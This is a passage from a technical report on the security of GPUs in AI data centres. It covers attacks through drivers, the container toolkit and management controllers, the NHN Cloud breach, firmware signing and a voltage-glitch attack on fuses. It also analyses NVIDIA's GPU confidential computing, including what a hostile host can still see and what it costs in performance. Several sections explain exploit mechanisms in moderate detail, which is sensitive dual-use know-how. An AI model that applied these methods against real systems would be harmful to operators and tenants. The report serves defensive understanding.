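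NVIDIA issued another security notice on 21 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it advises customers to enable ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor memory errors and restrict untrusted workloads. The A6000 results suggest that enabling both ECC and the IOMMU would turn most successful attacks into crashes. It would have stopped the demonstrated takeover that used detected errors, but not the one that used the silent error. For a workstation that runs only its owner's code, this is a good deal of protection for modest overhead. A provider that rents these cards to strangers still faces hourly crashes and the occasional silent error, so it should also avoid putting customers who distrust each other on the same card.

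Monitoring correctable errors can give some warning of an attack, because an attacker usually causes many of them before causing an error they can exploit. But Lin and colleagues found that NVIDIA's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising. The counter also helps attackers, since any user can read it to learn whether a bit has flipped.

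The driver could make page tables harder to attack by always keeping them in a separate part of memory, away from rows that users can hammer, or by placing them at random. Restricting smaller pages would also help, because they make GPUBreach practical by letting an attacker fill the first page-table area easily. However, this restriction could slow access to pages shared between CPU and GPU by up to 256 times. None of these changes would protect model weights from bit flips.

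A fuller solution needs new hardware. Memory chips could count how often each row is activated and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip, as engineers have proposed for newer CPU memory. A GPU could also store a cryptographic code with each page-table entry, which would reveal a change however many bits had flipped. Stronger ECC could correct more flips, but would take up more memory and bandwidth.

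## Drivers, firmware and management controllers

GPUBreach gained control of a host because NVIDIA's kernel driver used data from the GPU without checking it. Attackers can also exploit mistakes in privileged software without flipping bits. In late 2026, an intruder used flaws in NVIDIA's drivers to break into South Korea's National AI Data Center, and none of the published accounts mentions a memory fault.

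### The privileged code an accelerator brings with it

An accelerator brings with it several pieces of software that have more privileges on the server than any customer's program. An intruder who controls the kernel driver can read every program's memory, rewrite the GPU's page tables and change the IOMMU's settings. Security software on the same machine may miss this because the intruder can also alter the records that software relies on.

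Container tools get less attention. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of the machine's files but shares the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own kernel. Containers can't normally use a GPU, so NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives them access to the GPU's device files and driver libraries. To do this, it runs briefly with administrator (root) rights on the host each time a container starts.

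The GPU has its own firmware, including firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP). Flash chips on the card hold more firmware, which configures the GPU when the power comes on. Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor, memory and network connection. Administrators use it to remotely restart a server, reinstall its operating system or update its firmware. The BMC keeps working when the server is switched off.

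| Component | Where it runs | What an intruder could reach through it | Could the operating system notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Host CPU, at kernel level | All host memory, all GPU page tables | Not reliably |
| Container tools | Host CPU, as root, while a container starts | The host's files, and through them other containers | Often, because the tools make ordinary system calls |
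| vGPU manager | The hypervisor's host | Other tenants' virtual GPUs, possibly the host | The host might; a tenant's virtual machine could not |
| On-device firmware | Controllers inside the GPU | All GPU memory, plus host memory that the IOMMU allows | Only through odd messages or blocked DMA |
| Board firmware | Flash memory and small controllers on the card | The GPU's settings from power-on, even after a reinstallation | Only by checking the firmware itself |
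| BMC | Its own processor on the motherboard | Power, console, boot disk and much of the server's firmware | Seldom |

Components lower in the table are harder to inspect from the operating system and harder to clean up after a compromise. An administrator can remove a bad driver by reinstalling the host's software, but malicious code in a flash chip survives a reinstall.

### The breach at NHN Cloud

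NHN Cloud runs the National AI Data Center in Gwangju. About 200 institutions and commercial clients use the centre, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). On 6 December 2026, the company published a notice about a breach of the centre. The newspaper Herald Business reported the notice's contents the next day in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026).

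NHN Cloud confirmed that an outsider had gained access and installed malware. It dated the first attempt to about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. The attacker exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter a container, and the company later found malware on hypervisors. Some customers' virtual servers on an affected hypervisor had communicated with outside systems.

In response, NHN Cloud blocked two internet addresses and isolated the machines used in the attack. It also disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges that it believed had leaked. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), which summarises BleepingComputer's report on the notice, adds that the company restored the interface on 7 December and was still trying to determine when the breach took place.

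The company has not said which driver flaws the attacker used. NVIDIA had published five high-severity driver flaws on 30 September, most of which allowed an attacker to run code or gain privileges, but ThreatRoundup says it is unknown whether any of them was involved. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* lists other missing details: the driver version, the rights the attacker needed, the type of malware and the number of customer systems affected.

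NHN Cloud also hasn't explained how the attacker got from a container to the hypervisors. If the container ran directly on the hypervisor's host, one flaw in the kernel driver could have been enough, because a container shares its host's kernel. But cloud providers often run containers inside virtual machines, where the same flaw would give the attacker control of only the virtual machine's kernel. Getting further would take another flaw, perhaps in the hypervisor or the vGPU manager, or stolen administrator credentials. The compromised management tool and the revoked privileges are consistent with stolen credentials but don't prove that any were stolen.

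Reports also differ on what the attacker took. According to the headline of Fadilpašić's article, *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit* (2026), the provider reported no stolen data. Faisal writes that the company said the content of services on customers' servers had been exposed. 이 reports that the notice said only that NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal information. That statement doesn't cover model weights, training data or source code, which would probably be the most valuable data on such a site.

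### Driver flaws

NVIDIA releases security fixes for its drivers several times a year. An update in May 2026 fixed 14 flaws across its drivers and virtual GPU software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It was a use-after-free, in which software frees a piece of memory but keeps using the old address. If an attacker can place data there, the software will treat it as its own.

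GPU drivers are prone to use-after-free bugs because a program, the kernel and the GPU may all be using the same buffer at once. The driver has to keep the buffer until all of them have finished with it, even if the program crashes halfway through a job. The driver also accepts many device-specific commands from ordinary programs, and an attacker may find a case in any of them that the developers missed.

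OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing resources for research, told its members that the Linux driver flaws fixed that May appeared the most relevant to sites with shared GPUs. NVIDIA's October *Security Bulletin* (2025) describes a flaw through which a malicious virtual machine could make the vGPU manager use an uninitialized pointer. A successful attack might run code or disclose information outside the virtual machine, so the flaw threatened the isolation that vGPU customers pay for.

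In June 2025, Qualcomm disclosed three flaws in the software for its Adreno GPUs, which are used in phones, and said that Google's Threat Analysis Group had found signs of limited, targeted attacks using them. Two of the flaws (CVE-2025-21479 and CVE-2025-21480) let a program run unauthorized GPU commands, which could corrupt memory. The third (CVE-2025-27038) was a use-after-free bug that attackers could reach through the Chrome browser.

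Phone GPUs are attractive targets because almost every app is allowed to use the GPU, so even an app that can do little else can send requests to the GPU's driver. Qualcomm gave phone makers fixes in May, but each maker then had to test them and send them to its own customers.

### Container-toolkit flaws

In September 2024, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. When a container starts, the toolkit checks certain file paths and then mounts the files at those paths in the container. A specially made container image could redirect a path after the check, causing the toolkit to mount the host's entire file system in the container.

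This gave the attacker read-only access to the host's files. Linux programs often take commands through sockets, which appear as files, and read-only access to the file system doesn't prevent sending commands through them. The attacker could therefore tell the software that manages containers to start a new one with full rights over the host.

NVIDIA released an incomplete fix that September. Researchers found a way around it, tracked as CVE-2025-23359, which NVIDIA fixed in February 2025.

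Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266 the following July. As a container starts, the toolkit runs a small helper program as root on the host. The helper inherited environment variables, which are named settings, from the container image. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before it starts. The helper's working directory was the container's file system, so a malicious image could set the variable and supply the library. The helper would then run the attacker's code as root, outside the container.

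Wiz needed only a three-line build file to make such an image. It estimated that 37 per cent of cloud environments had a vulnerable version of the toolkit. NVIDIA released a fixed version, and administrators who couldn't install it straight away could switch off the optional feature that used the helper.

Both flaws are particularly dangerous for AI services that run images supplied by customers, because a malicious customer already has a way to run code there. On a private server, a user might unknowingly run the same attack by downloading an image advertised as containing a useful model. Putting each customer's containers in a separate virtual machine would limit the damage to that customer. KBY Technologies points out that NHN Cloud has not linked its breach to the toolkit. The toolkit and the driver need separate updates.

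### Management controllers

Many server makers use baseboard management controller (BMC) software from AMI. In March 2025, the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in that software with the maximum severity score of 10. The software accepted a request without a password if a header indicated that the request came from the server itself. An attacker elsewhere on the network could forge the header and create an administrator account.

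With that account, an intruder can restart the server, boot it from another disk, or install altered firmware. Eclypsium warned that an attacker might also damage the hardware or leave the machine restarting endlessly. The models it confirmed as vulnerable include HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight NVIDIA data-centre GPUs.

AMI had fixed the flaw by the time it was disclosed, but server makers had to add the fix to their own firmware, and their customers then had to take machines out of service to install it. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. It was the first BMC flaw on the list.

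NVIDIA's eight-GPU HGX boards have an additional controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), which monitors the GPUs and updates their firmware. On 4 March 2025, NVIDIA published a high-severity bulletin about flaws in the HMC on Hopper boards. One of them, CVE-2024-0114, could let someone with administrator rights on the BMC gain administrator rights on the HMC too. On a machine with both this flaw and AMI's, an intruder could therefore enter through the motherboard's BMC and reach the GPU board without going through the operating system.

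Renting a whole machine removes most of the risks that come from sharing, but not this one. In 2019, Eclypsium rented a physical server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its BMC firmware, and returned it. When the researchers rented the same server again, the change was still there. IBM responded by reinstalling the BMC firmware between customers. A GPU provider that rents out whole servers needs to reinstall the firmware on the BMC, the HMC and the GPU cards between customers, and clear the memory.

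Operators usually protect management controllers by putting them on a separate network that neither tenants nor the internet can reach. This would have stopped most remote attacks that exploited AMI's flaw. It does less against an intruder who already controls the host, because the host has a direct connection to its own BMC.

### How a GPU checks its own firmware

Secure boot is a way to prevent a device from starting with altered firmware. Each stage of startup checks the next before running it, beginning with code or circuits that nobody can change after manufacture.

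On a Hopper data-centre GPU, a separate security chip on the board, called the external root of trust, checks the firmware in the card's flash memory before the GPU starts. Inside the GPU, a controller called the FSP starts from permanent code in the chip and loads signed firmware. It then checks the first code that the GSP will run, and that code checks the rest of the GSP's firmware. SEC2, a controller for security work such as decryption, also accepts only signed firmware.

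The kernel driver loads the GSP's firmware from the host's disk each time the GPU starts, so a hostile host can supply any file. NVIDIA's published driver code shows that the host sends the FSP on a Hopper GPU the location of the first piece of code, a 384-bit hash, a 3,072-bit public key and a 3,072-bit signature.

A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different number. NVIDIA signs the hash of a firmware file with a private key. To check the firmware, a controller computes the hash and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches. The controller must also compare the public key with a value fixed in the hardware to confirm that the key is NVIDIA's. Otherwise, an attacker could sign malicious code with a new private key and supply the matching public key.

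A valid signature proves that someone with NVIDIA's private key signed exactly those bytes, but not that the signer was NVIDIA. In 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ stole two of NVIDIA's certificates for signing Windows software, and attackers soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. These were not the keys that protect GPU firmware, but an attacker who stole those keys could sign malicious firmware that secure boot would accept.

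Signed code can also contain mistakes. NVIDIA signs a driver or firmware file because it came from NVIDIA's own developers, but they can't guarantee that it has no flaws. The signature is also checked only when the code loads, and it stays valid even if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running firmware.

Old firmware can remain a risk after a flaw is fixed. If NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw in version 2 of its firmware, version 1 still has a valid signature, so a hostile host could load it and exploit the flaw. Chips prevent this with fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer can set permanently to record the oldest version the chip may run. Some of NVIDIA's controllers use them this way. Once a fuse is set, customers can never go back to the older firmware, even if the new version causes trouble, so a manufacturer has some reason to delay setting it.

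The code that checks signatures may be faulty too. In 2025, the security company Binarly showed how to install altered firmware on the BMCs in some Supermicro servers. The firmware image contained a table listing which parts to include in the hash. An attacker could change the table so that the BMC checked an untouched copy of the original code and then ran something else. Supermicro had already fixed a similar flaw, but Binarly found a way round the fix.

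### Voltage faults on the GA100

Secure boot depends on the hardware reading its fuses correctly. In November 2026, a researcher who publishes as Kate showed that NVIDIA's GA100, the chip in the A100 data-centre GPU, can misread them. Antipov (2026) describes the work in *Один провал напряжения против заводской защиты NVIDIA*.

NVIDIA also sold the GA100, with many of its features disabled, in the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card. The chip has 16,384 fuses, which determine how much memory and how many compute units a customer can use. On the mining card, the fuses left 8 GB of memory and 70 streaming multiprocessors available.

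Kate connected two wires to the card, changed a connection to its voltage regulator, and used a small microcontroller board to briefly disturb the chip's voltage during startup. If the timing was right, the fuse controller misread its protection settings and allowed her to write new values. Most attempts failed, so the equipment restarted the card repeatedly. Antipov reports that finding a successful sequence took between one and 48 hours, depending on the individual chip.

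The modified card had about 120 to 126 working multiprocessors. In one test of 16-bit arithmetic, it was about 18 per cent faster than a factory-made A100. Nine of the ten 8 GB mining cards that Kate examined turned out to have 80 GB of working memory, and the other had 64 GB. Getting NVLink to work required changing the board further and bypassing a firmware check.

That last detail matters more for security than the speed does. Someone with physical access to the card got past limits that NVIDIA had set in hardware and at least one firmware check. But the work was meant to unlock features, and Antipov doesn't report that Kate extracted secret keys or ran firmware of her own choosing on the controllers that protect the GPU. The GA100 also belongs to the generation before Hopper and lacks the FSP, so the experiment doesn't show how Hopper's secure boot would hold up against the same methods.

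The attack requires physical access, so a cloud tenant could not carry it out, but a data centre's operator could, and so could anyone who handles a card before its final owner installs it. A modified mining card may now pass for an A100, which is an immediate concern for anyone buying a used one.

A driver update can't make a chip resistant to voltage changes, but designers can add sensors that reset the chip when its voltage drops, or make it read important fuses more than once. If a disturbance corrupts one reading in 10,000 attempts, it would corrupt two independent readings only about once in 100 million. Back-to-back readings are not independent, because a slightly longer disturbance could corrupt both, so the chip should separate them by an unpredictable delay.

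### Remedies, and which flaws they would have stopped

Rewriting drivers in a memory-safe language would prevent many use-after-free errors and buffer overflows. Rust's compiler rejects most code that could use memory after freeing it, and a Rust program stops if it tries to go past the end of an array. Linux developers are writing a new driver for NVIDIA GPUs, called Nova, in Rust. NVIDIA writes some of its security-critical firmware in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove that a program has no errors of certain kinds.

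A memory-safe language would not have stopped the container-toolkit flaws. Much of the toolkit is already written in Go, which is memory-safe, and the helper program ran the attacker's library because it followed Linux's rules for loading libraries. The flaw in AMI's login check was also a logic error, which no compiler would have caught. A driver written in Rust also needs some code that the compiler can't check, especially where the driver communicates with the hardware.

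A smaller driver has fewer places for mistakes, but Nova can be fairly small because it leaves much of the GPU's management to the GSP, whose firmware is closed and takes up tens of megabytes. A flaw in that firmware would be harder for outsiders to find and for the operating system to detect. However, the IOMMU can restrict what the GSP does to the host, whereas nothing restricts a kernel driver. Moving code from the driver to the device therefore improves the host's security but may do little to protect data in GPU memory.

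Operators can expose less of an existing driver without rewriting any code. For example, a container that only runs a language model does not need the driver's display functions, so an administrator can leave them out.

NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel driver in 2022, but not of its firmware or user libraries. Open code helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, but it also lets defenders repair them. Liu and colleagues, for example, needed the open driver to isolate memory faults in NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service.

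A driver written in any language also needs to copy the GPU's messages and check the copies before using them, as GPUBreach recommends. Rust would catch a length that is too large for the buffer, but it would not stop the device from changing a value in shared memory after the driver checks it and before the driver reads it again. Copying short control messages takes almost no time, so developers have little excuse not to do it. Copying large amounts of data takes longer, but the driver seldom needs to examine that data.

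Faster patching would improve security the most in the short term, since each published fix shows attackers how to exploit machines that lack it. But replacing a GPU's kernel driver means stopping all the work on that GPU, and a training job may have been running for weeks. On phones, a fix has to pass through more companies before it reaches the user. In November 2022, Google's Project Zero found that every phone it tested with an Arm Mali GPU still had flaws that Arm had fixed that summer.

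Some operators aren't sure they need to patch. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, the operator of a financial company's servers asks whether the May 2026 fix is mandatory on a network with no outside connection, since the flaw requires local access. Local access here means only that the attacker can run a program on the machine. Isolation from the internet keeps most outsiders from doing that, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee or malicious code in an installed package. The operator had no enterprise support licence, and Dell, which made the servers, had referred the question to NVIDIA.

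A tenant can't install a patch on the provider's host. ThreatRoundup suggests asking the provider about its driver version, and a tenant might reasonably ask the same about the container toolkit and the BMC. For now, the tenant usually can't verify the answers.

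## Extending trusted execution from the CPU to the GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected space that reduces how much a tenant has to trust the provider. The machine's operator, the hypervisor, and the host's operating system and drivers still run the rest of the machine, but they can't read what is inside the TEE or change it undetected.

CPUs have supported trusted execution for years. Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single program, so programmers must decide which part of an application goes inside. Newer designs, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The protected machine is called a confidential VM, and each one has its own temporary key. The CPU's memory controller uses that key to encrypt data on the way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back.

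A TEE does not guarantee that the work will run, because the operator can switch off the server, take away the GPU, or never schedule the virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's design by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, puts elaborate physical attacks out of scope, such as opening a chip's package to probe the wiring. Designers often exclude side channels too. A TEE also doesn't fix bugs in the tenant's own code. If a model server has a buffer overflow, an attacker can still exploit it by sending a request.

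Wang and Oswald add that a TEE's security depends on trusting the manufacturer and is hard to prove rigorously. Cryptographic methods such as homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, don't require that trust, but they are slower and harder to deploy.

A confidential VM blocks all devices from its private memory because any of them could be hostile. For a disk or a network card, the VM encrypts the data and places it in a shared buffer, and the device can store or send it without decrypting it. A GPU has to multiply the unencrypted weights, so it must also block access by the host. An ordinary GPU accepts commands from whoever controls its kernel driver, which may be the host.

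### Graviton and HIX

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) enforces isolation inside the GPU. The kernel driver normally writes the GPU's page tables, so a hostile driver could map a victim's memory into an attacker's address space. Under Graviton, the driver must send each request to the GPU's command processor, which records each page's owner and rejects any mapping that would expose a protected program's memory. This required new hardware because existing GPUs had no component that could enforce the rule if all the software on the host was hostile.

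The changes affected only the command processor and other peripheral parts, such as the PCIe interface. The designers left the GPU's memory unencrypted because server GPUs stack it inside the same package as the processor, and they judged that an attacker could hardly tap the connection between the two. They had no GPU with the new functions, so they emulated those functions on ordinary NVIDIA cards. Machine learning programs ran with 17 to 33 per cent overhead, mostly from encryption.

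*Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes HIX, a design that changes the CPU's side without modifying the GPU. HIX moves the critical parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an SGX enclave, and only that enclave may control the GPU. But the operating system still controls which addresses lead to the GPU, so it could redirect the enclave's commands. To prevent this, HIX needs new CPU instructions to register the GPU's addresses, an extra check in the CPU's memory unit, and a lock on the PCIe hardware that routes traffic to devices.

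The HIX prototype was also an emulation, connected to a real GPU, and it slowed a standard set of GPU benchmarks by 26 per cent on average. HIX did not protect against an attacker who injected packets into the PCIe link or physically read the card's memory.

Hunt, Jia and colleagues objected in *Telekine* that proposals like these ignored side channels, and demonstrated an attack to show how serious the omission was. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) objected that the proposals required hardware changes, which take a long time to reach production. Their alternative, Honeycomb, uses only software and analyses each GPU program's code when it loads. NVIDIA could change its own chips, and it introduced the first commercial trusted execution for GPUs with its Hopper generation.

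### How NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing starts

NVIDIA's design requires a confidential VM. The host passes a whole GPU through to the VM, and the kernel driver runs inside the VM. Unlike Graviton, the design therefore doesn't have to defend the GPU against the driver, but it adds the driver and the VM's operating system to the trusted computing base. Anyone who breaks into the confidential VM also gets the data on the GPU, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites a long list of published attacks on SEV-SNP and TDX.

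NVIDIA documents little of what happens next. The IBM and Ohio State team reconstructed it on an H100 by adding logging to the open-source kernel driver, intercepting calls to an encryption library, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

Once the GPU has checked its own firmware, the driver and the GPU System Processor (GSP) agree on a shared secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices. They derive all the other keys from this secret. An H100 has 44, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*:

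- six for the GSP: two for commands and replies, two for memory transfers, and two for reports of memory faults
- six for SEC2, the GPU's security controller: an encryption key and a signing key each for user programs, the kernel driver and memory wiping
- 32 for the copy engines: eight engines, each with separate keys for the two directions and for user and kernel software (8 × 2 × 2)

The separation limits the damage if a key leaks. For example, a program that holds the user keys for copying data can't use them to forge messages between the driver and the GSP.

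The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a "compute protected region". Data there is unencrypted, and a hardware firewall blocks the host's access to it. When a compute unit uses this region, the GPU blocks that unit from accessing any memory outside it, so a GPU program can't simply write secrets into memory that the host can read.

Leaving the memory unencrypted relies on Graviton's argument that an attacker can't easily get at memory inside the processor's package. That argument suits the H100 but is weaker for the newer RTX Pro 6000, whose GDDR7 memory chips sit on the board, outside the package. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, also ran this card in confidential mode. If NVIDIA leaves its memory unencrypted too, someone with physical access has an easier target.

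The firewall also covers the GPU's control registers, which the host normally reaches through a 16 MB window. The researchers read the whole window 4 bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the fields returned a value. With it on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 fields, still returned a value. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of its registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the 1,042 are dangerous. The scan didn't test whether the host could write to the fields.

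### One block of weights on its way to the GPU

Suppose a tenant loads 64 MB of a model's weights:

1. The confidential VM reads the encrypted file from disk and decrypts it in its private memory.
2. NVIDIA's CUDA library encrypts the weights again, with a key that it shares with one of the GPU's copy engines. The method, AES-GCM, also produces an authentication tag that reveals any later change.
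3. The library puts the encrypted weights and their tags in a staging buffer, a piece of memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all access.
4. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe by DMA, checks the tags, decrypts the weights, and writes them to the protected region.
5. The compute units read the weights from there as usual.

The host can copy the staging buffer or record the PCIe traffic, but it gets only encrypted data. If the host changes a bit, the authentication tag no longer matches. It can't substitute an older block either, because each side keeps a counter that is used in the encryption, and an old block has the wrong count. Results return the same way, encrypted with a different key. When the virtual machine frees GPU memory, SEC2 overwrites it with zeros.

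The researchers partly inferred steps 2 to 4 because the CUDA library is closed source. They saw it fetch the right keys and call the encryption library, but they couldn't follow the data itself. Asad and Grunseid later found some support for the inference in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). As 8.25 GiB travelled from a B200 GPU to the CPU, they recorded 17,505 decryptions of about 517 KB each, a size that matched the staging buffers.

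If the pieces are the same size in the other direction, the 64 MB block crosses in about 125 pieces. Asad and Grunseid measured 9.64 gigabytes per second for copies of this size, so the transfer takes about 7 milliseconds. It would take just over 1 millisecond with confidential mode off.

### What the host can still see

Model weights are only part of the traffic between the confidential VM and the GPU. The IBM and Ohio State researchers identified six paths between the two and examined each.

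| Path | What stays protected | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands between the driver and the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, sequence numbers and message sizes |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing, which separates 4,096-byte transfers from small ones |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | When a new fault arrives |
| Unified virtual memory | Contents, and most of the command queues | The queue pointers, signed commands and completion signals of one setup channel |
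| Memory wiping | Commands, against changes | The commands themselves, and the signal that wiping has finished |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

None of these tests recovered a weight, a prompt or a reply. The most exposed path was the command queue between the driver and the GSP. The queue's contents are encrypted but its headers are not, and a table in shared memory lists the address of every part of the queue. The table's first entry is its own address, so the host can find the table by scanning memory for a page that begins with its own address.

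The host can see from the headers when the driver sends commands and can sometimes infer what kind they are. It might also make the GPU skip a command or run one twice by changing the queue's read and write positions, but it can't write its own commands.

One of the exposed values is the number of queue entries that a message occupies. This appears to be the number that the GPUBreach attack overwrote to gain root while confidential mode was off. It is an open question whether a hostile host could use it the same way against a driver inside a confidential VM. The possibility is worrying because the driver copies each message into private memory before checking it.

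SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so its signal that it has finished wiping memory is unencrypted. A host that forged this signal might make the driver treat memory as clean before the wipe is complete. The researchers recommend encrypting the queue headers and making transfer times more uniform, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

Encryption also doesn't hide how often data crosses the link. A language model normally sends a small result back to the CPU after each step, so a host that counted these transfers could probably estimate the length of a reply, as the attackers in neighbouring MIG instances did. NVIDIA disables its profiling tools and one kind of GPU timer in confidential mode to limit timing attacks, but Asad and Grunseid used a different GPU timer, and the host can time transfers with its own clock.

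### Several GPUs, and direct access to private memory

Large models need several GPUs, but the first software for the H100 allowed only one per confidential VM. NVIDIA then added a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs. For speed, it leaves NVLink traffic among the GPUs unencrypted, so the provider must give the entire group of connected GPUs to one tenant.

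Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic as well, so tenants can share a server. Yin and Wang divided a machine with eight B300s and ran two confidential VMs at once, each with two GPUs. Each VM could detect only its own GPUs. Data moved between the two GPUs in a VM at 510 gigabytes per second, far faster than it could reach the CPU. The machine allows groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Host software called Fabric Manager sets up the connections between them, and the tenant can't yet verify that software or the routes it has programmed. A tenant using several GPUs must therefore trust the operator to connect them correctly, which isn't necessary with a single GPU.

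The staging buffer is the other main limitation. Engineers have designed a replacement based on TDISP, a standard for attaching a device to a confidential VM. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. The device first proves its identity and what firmware it is running. If the VM accepts the evidence, the IOMMU lets the device read and write the VM's private memory directly, while hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. Software no longer has to encrypt each block, so programmers can't leave one unprotected by mistake.

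Direct access also requires more trust in the GPU. At present, a GPU with compromised firmware can read only what the virtual machine sends it or leaves in shared memory. With TDISP, it could read any private memory that the virtual machine had given it access to.

Deployments have not caught up with the standard. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added the first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and its developers planned the rest for later versions. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system with B200 GPUs and an Intel CPU.

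Confidential mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data for another server has to pass through the CPU and the staging buffers. This is an obstacle for services that spread a model over many servers, although Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the overhead.

### What it costs

Arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost full speed under trusted execution. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8 per cent of its normal rate. But the speed of copying data from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. How much a real service slows down therefore depends mostly on how often the two processors exchange data.

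Yin and Wang work for Phala Network, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both companies sell confidential computing, so they have an interest in low figures, though both teams also published high ones. Wang, Waqas and Smith, who work for Anonym, a part of Mozilla, tested a Google Cloud machine with one GPU (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). All three studies used Intel's TDX.

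| Study | GPUs | Model and load | Cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% less throughput | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% less throughput | Not measured |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1% less throughput | CPU–GPU link mostly idle |
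| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests at once | 21% less throughput | Small copies that block other work |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once, standard software | 39% less throughput | GPU waits for copies to the CPU |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once, patched software | Under 1% less throughput | Little left |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, patched software | About 3% less throughput | NVLink encryption |
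| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 13% longer per step | NVLink encryption |

Wang and colleagues give the losses as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the confidential speed instead of the normal one. Users would also notice that replies start later, because the average time to the first token rose by 22 per cent for Mistral and 28 per cent for Qwen. The Qwen service stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, and at about 40 without it. An operator who tested only under light load could therefore buy too few GPUs.

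Asad and Grunseid found that each command the CPU submits to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, which explains part of the slowdown. When the serving software vLLM generated text for eight requests together, it submitted about 185 commands per step, for an expected delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally takes 4.51. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and submitting it as one unit, called a CUDA graph. In a synthetic test, using a graph of the whole step reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

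The 39 per cent loss came from time the GPU spent idle. Serving software usually copies each step's tokens to the CPU while the GPU starts the next step. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish before it can give the GPU more work, even if it requested an asynchronous copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the wait to a separate thread, which removed nearly all the loss on one GPU. Their worst case, with long prompts and replies, still lost 6.5 per cent.

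Yin and Wang got a similar result by changing one vLLM setting to turn off the overlap, which speeds up an ordinary GPU but was slowing down the confidential one. Throughput in confidential mode rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 with confidential mode off.

The slowdown from NVLink encryption is harder to avoid, because software can only reduce the amount of data that GPUs exchange. Encryption slowed exchanges among groups of GPUs by about 10 per cent. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the throughput. Most of the traffic that matters comes from processing the prompt, so the loss is largest when replies are short. It was 14 per cent with 256-token replies and between about 1 and 5 per cent with 2,048-token replies across several measurements.

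Loading a model is also slow. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load on a B300 with the default software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader by Yin and Wang that used several protected connections to the GPU in parallel. Servers that keep part of their key-value cache in the CPU's memory are also delayed each time they fetch it back. In one test, this increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

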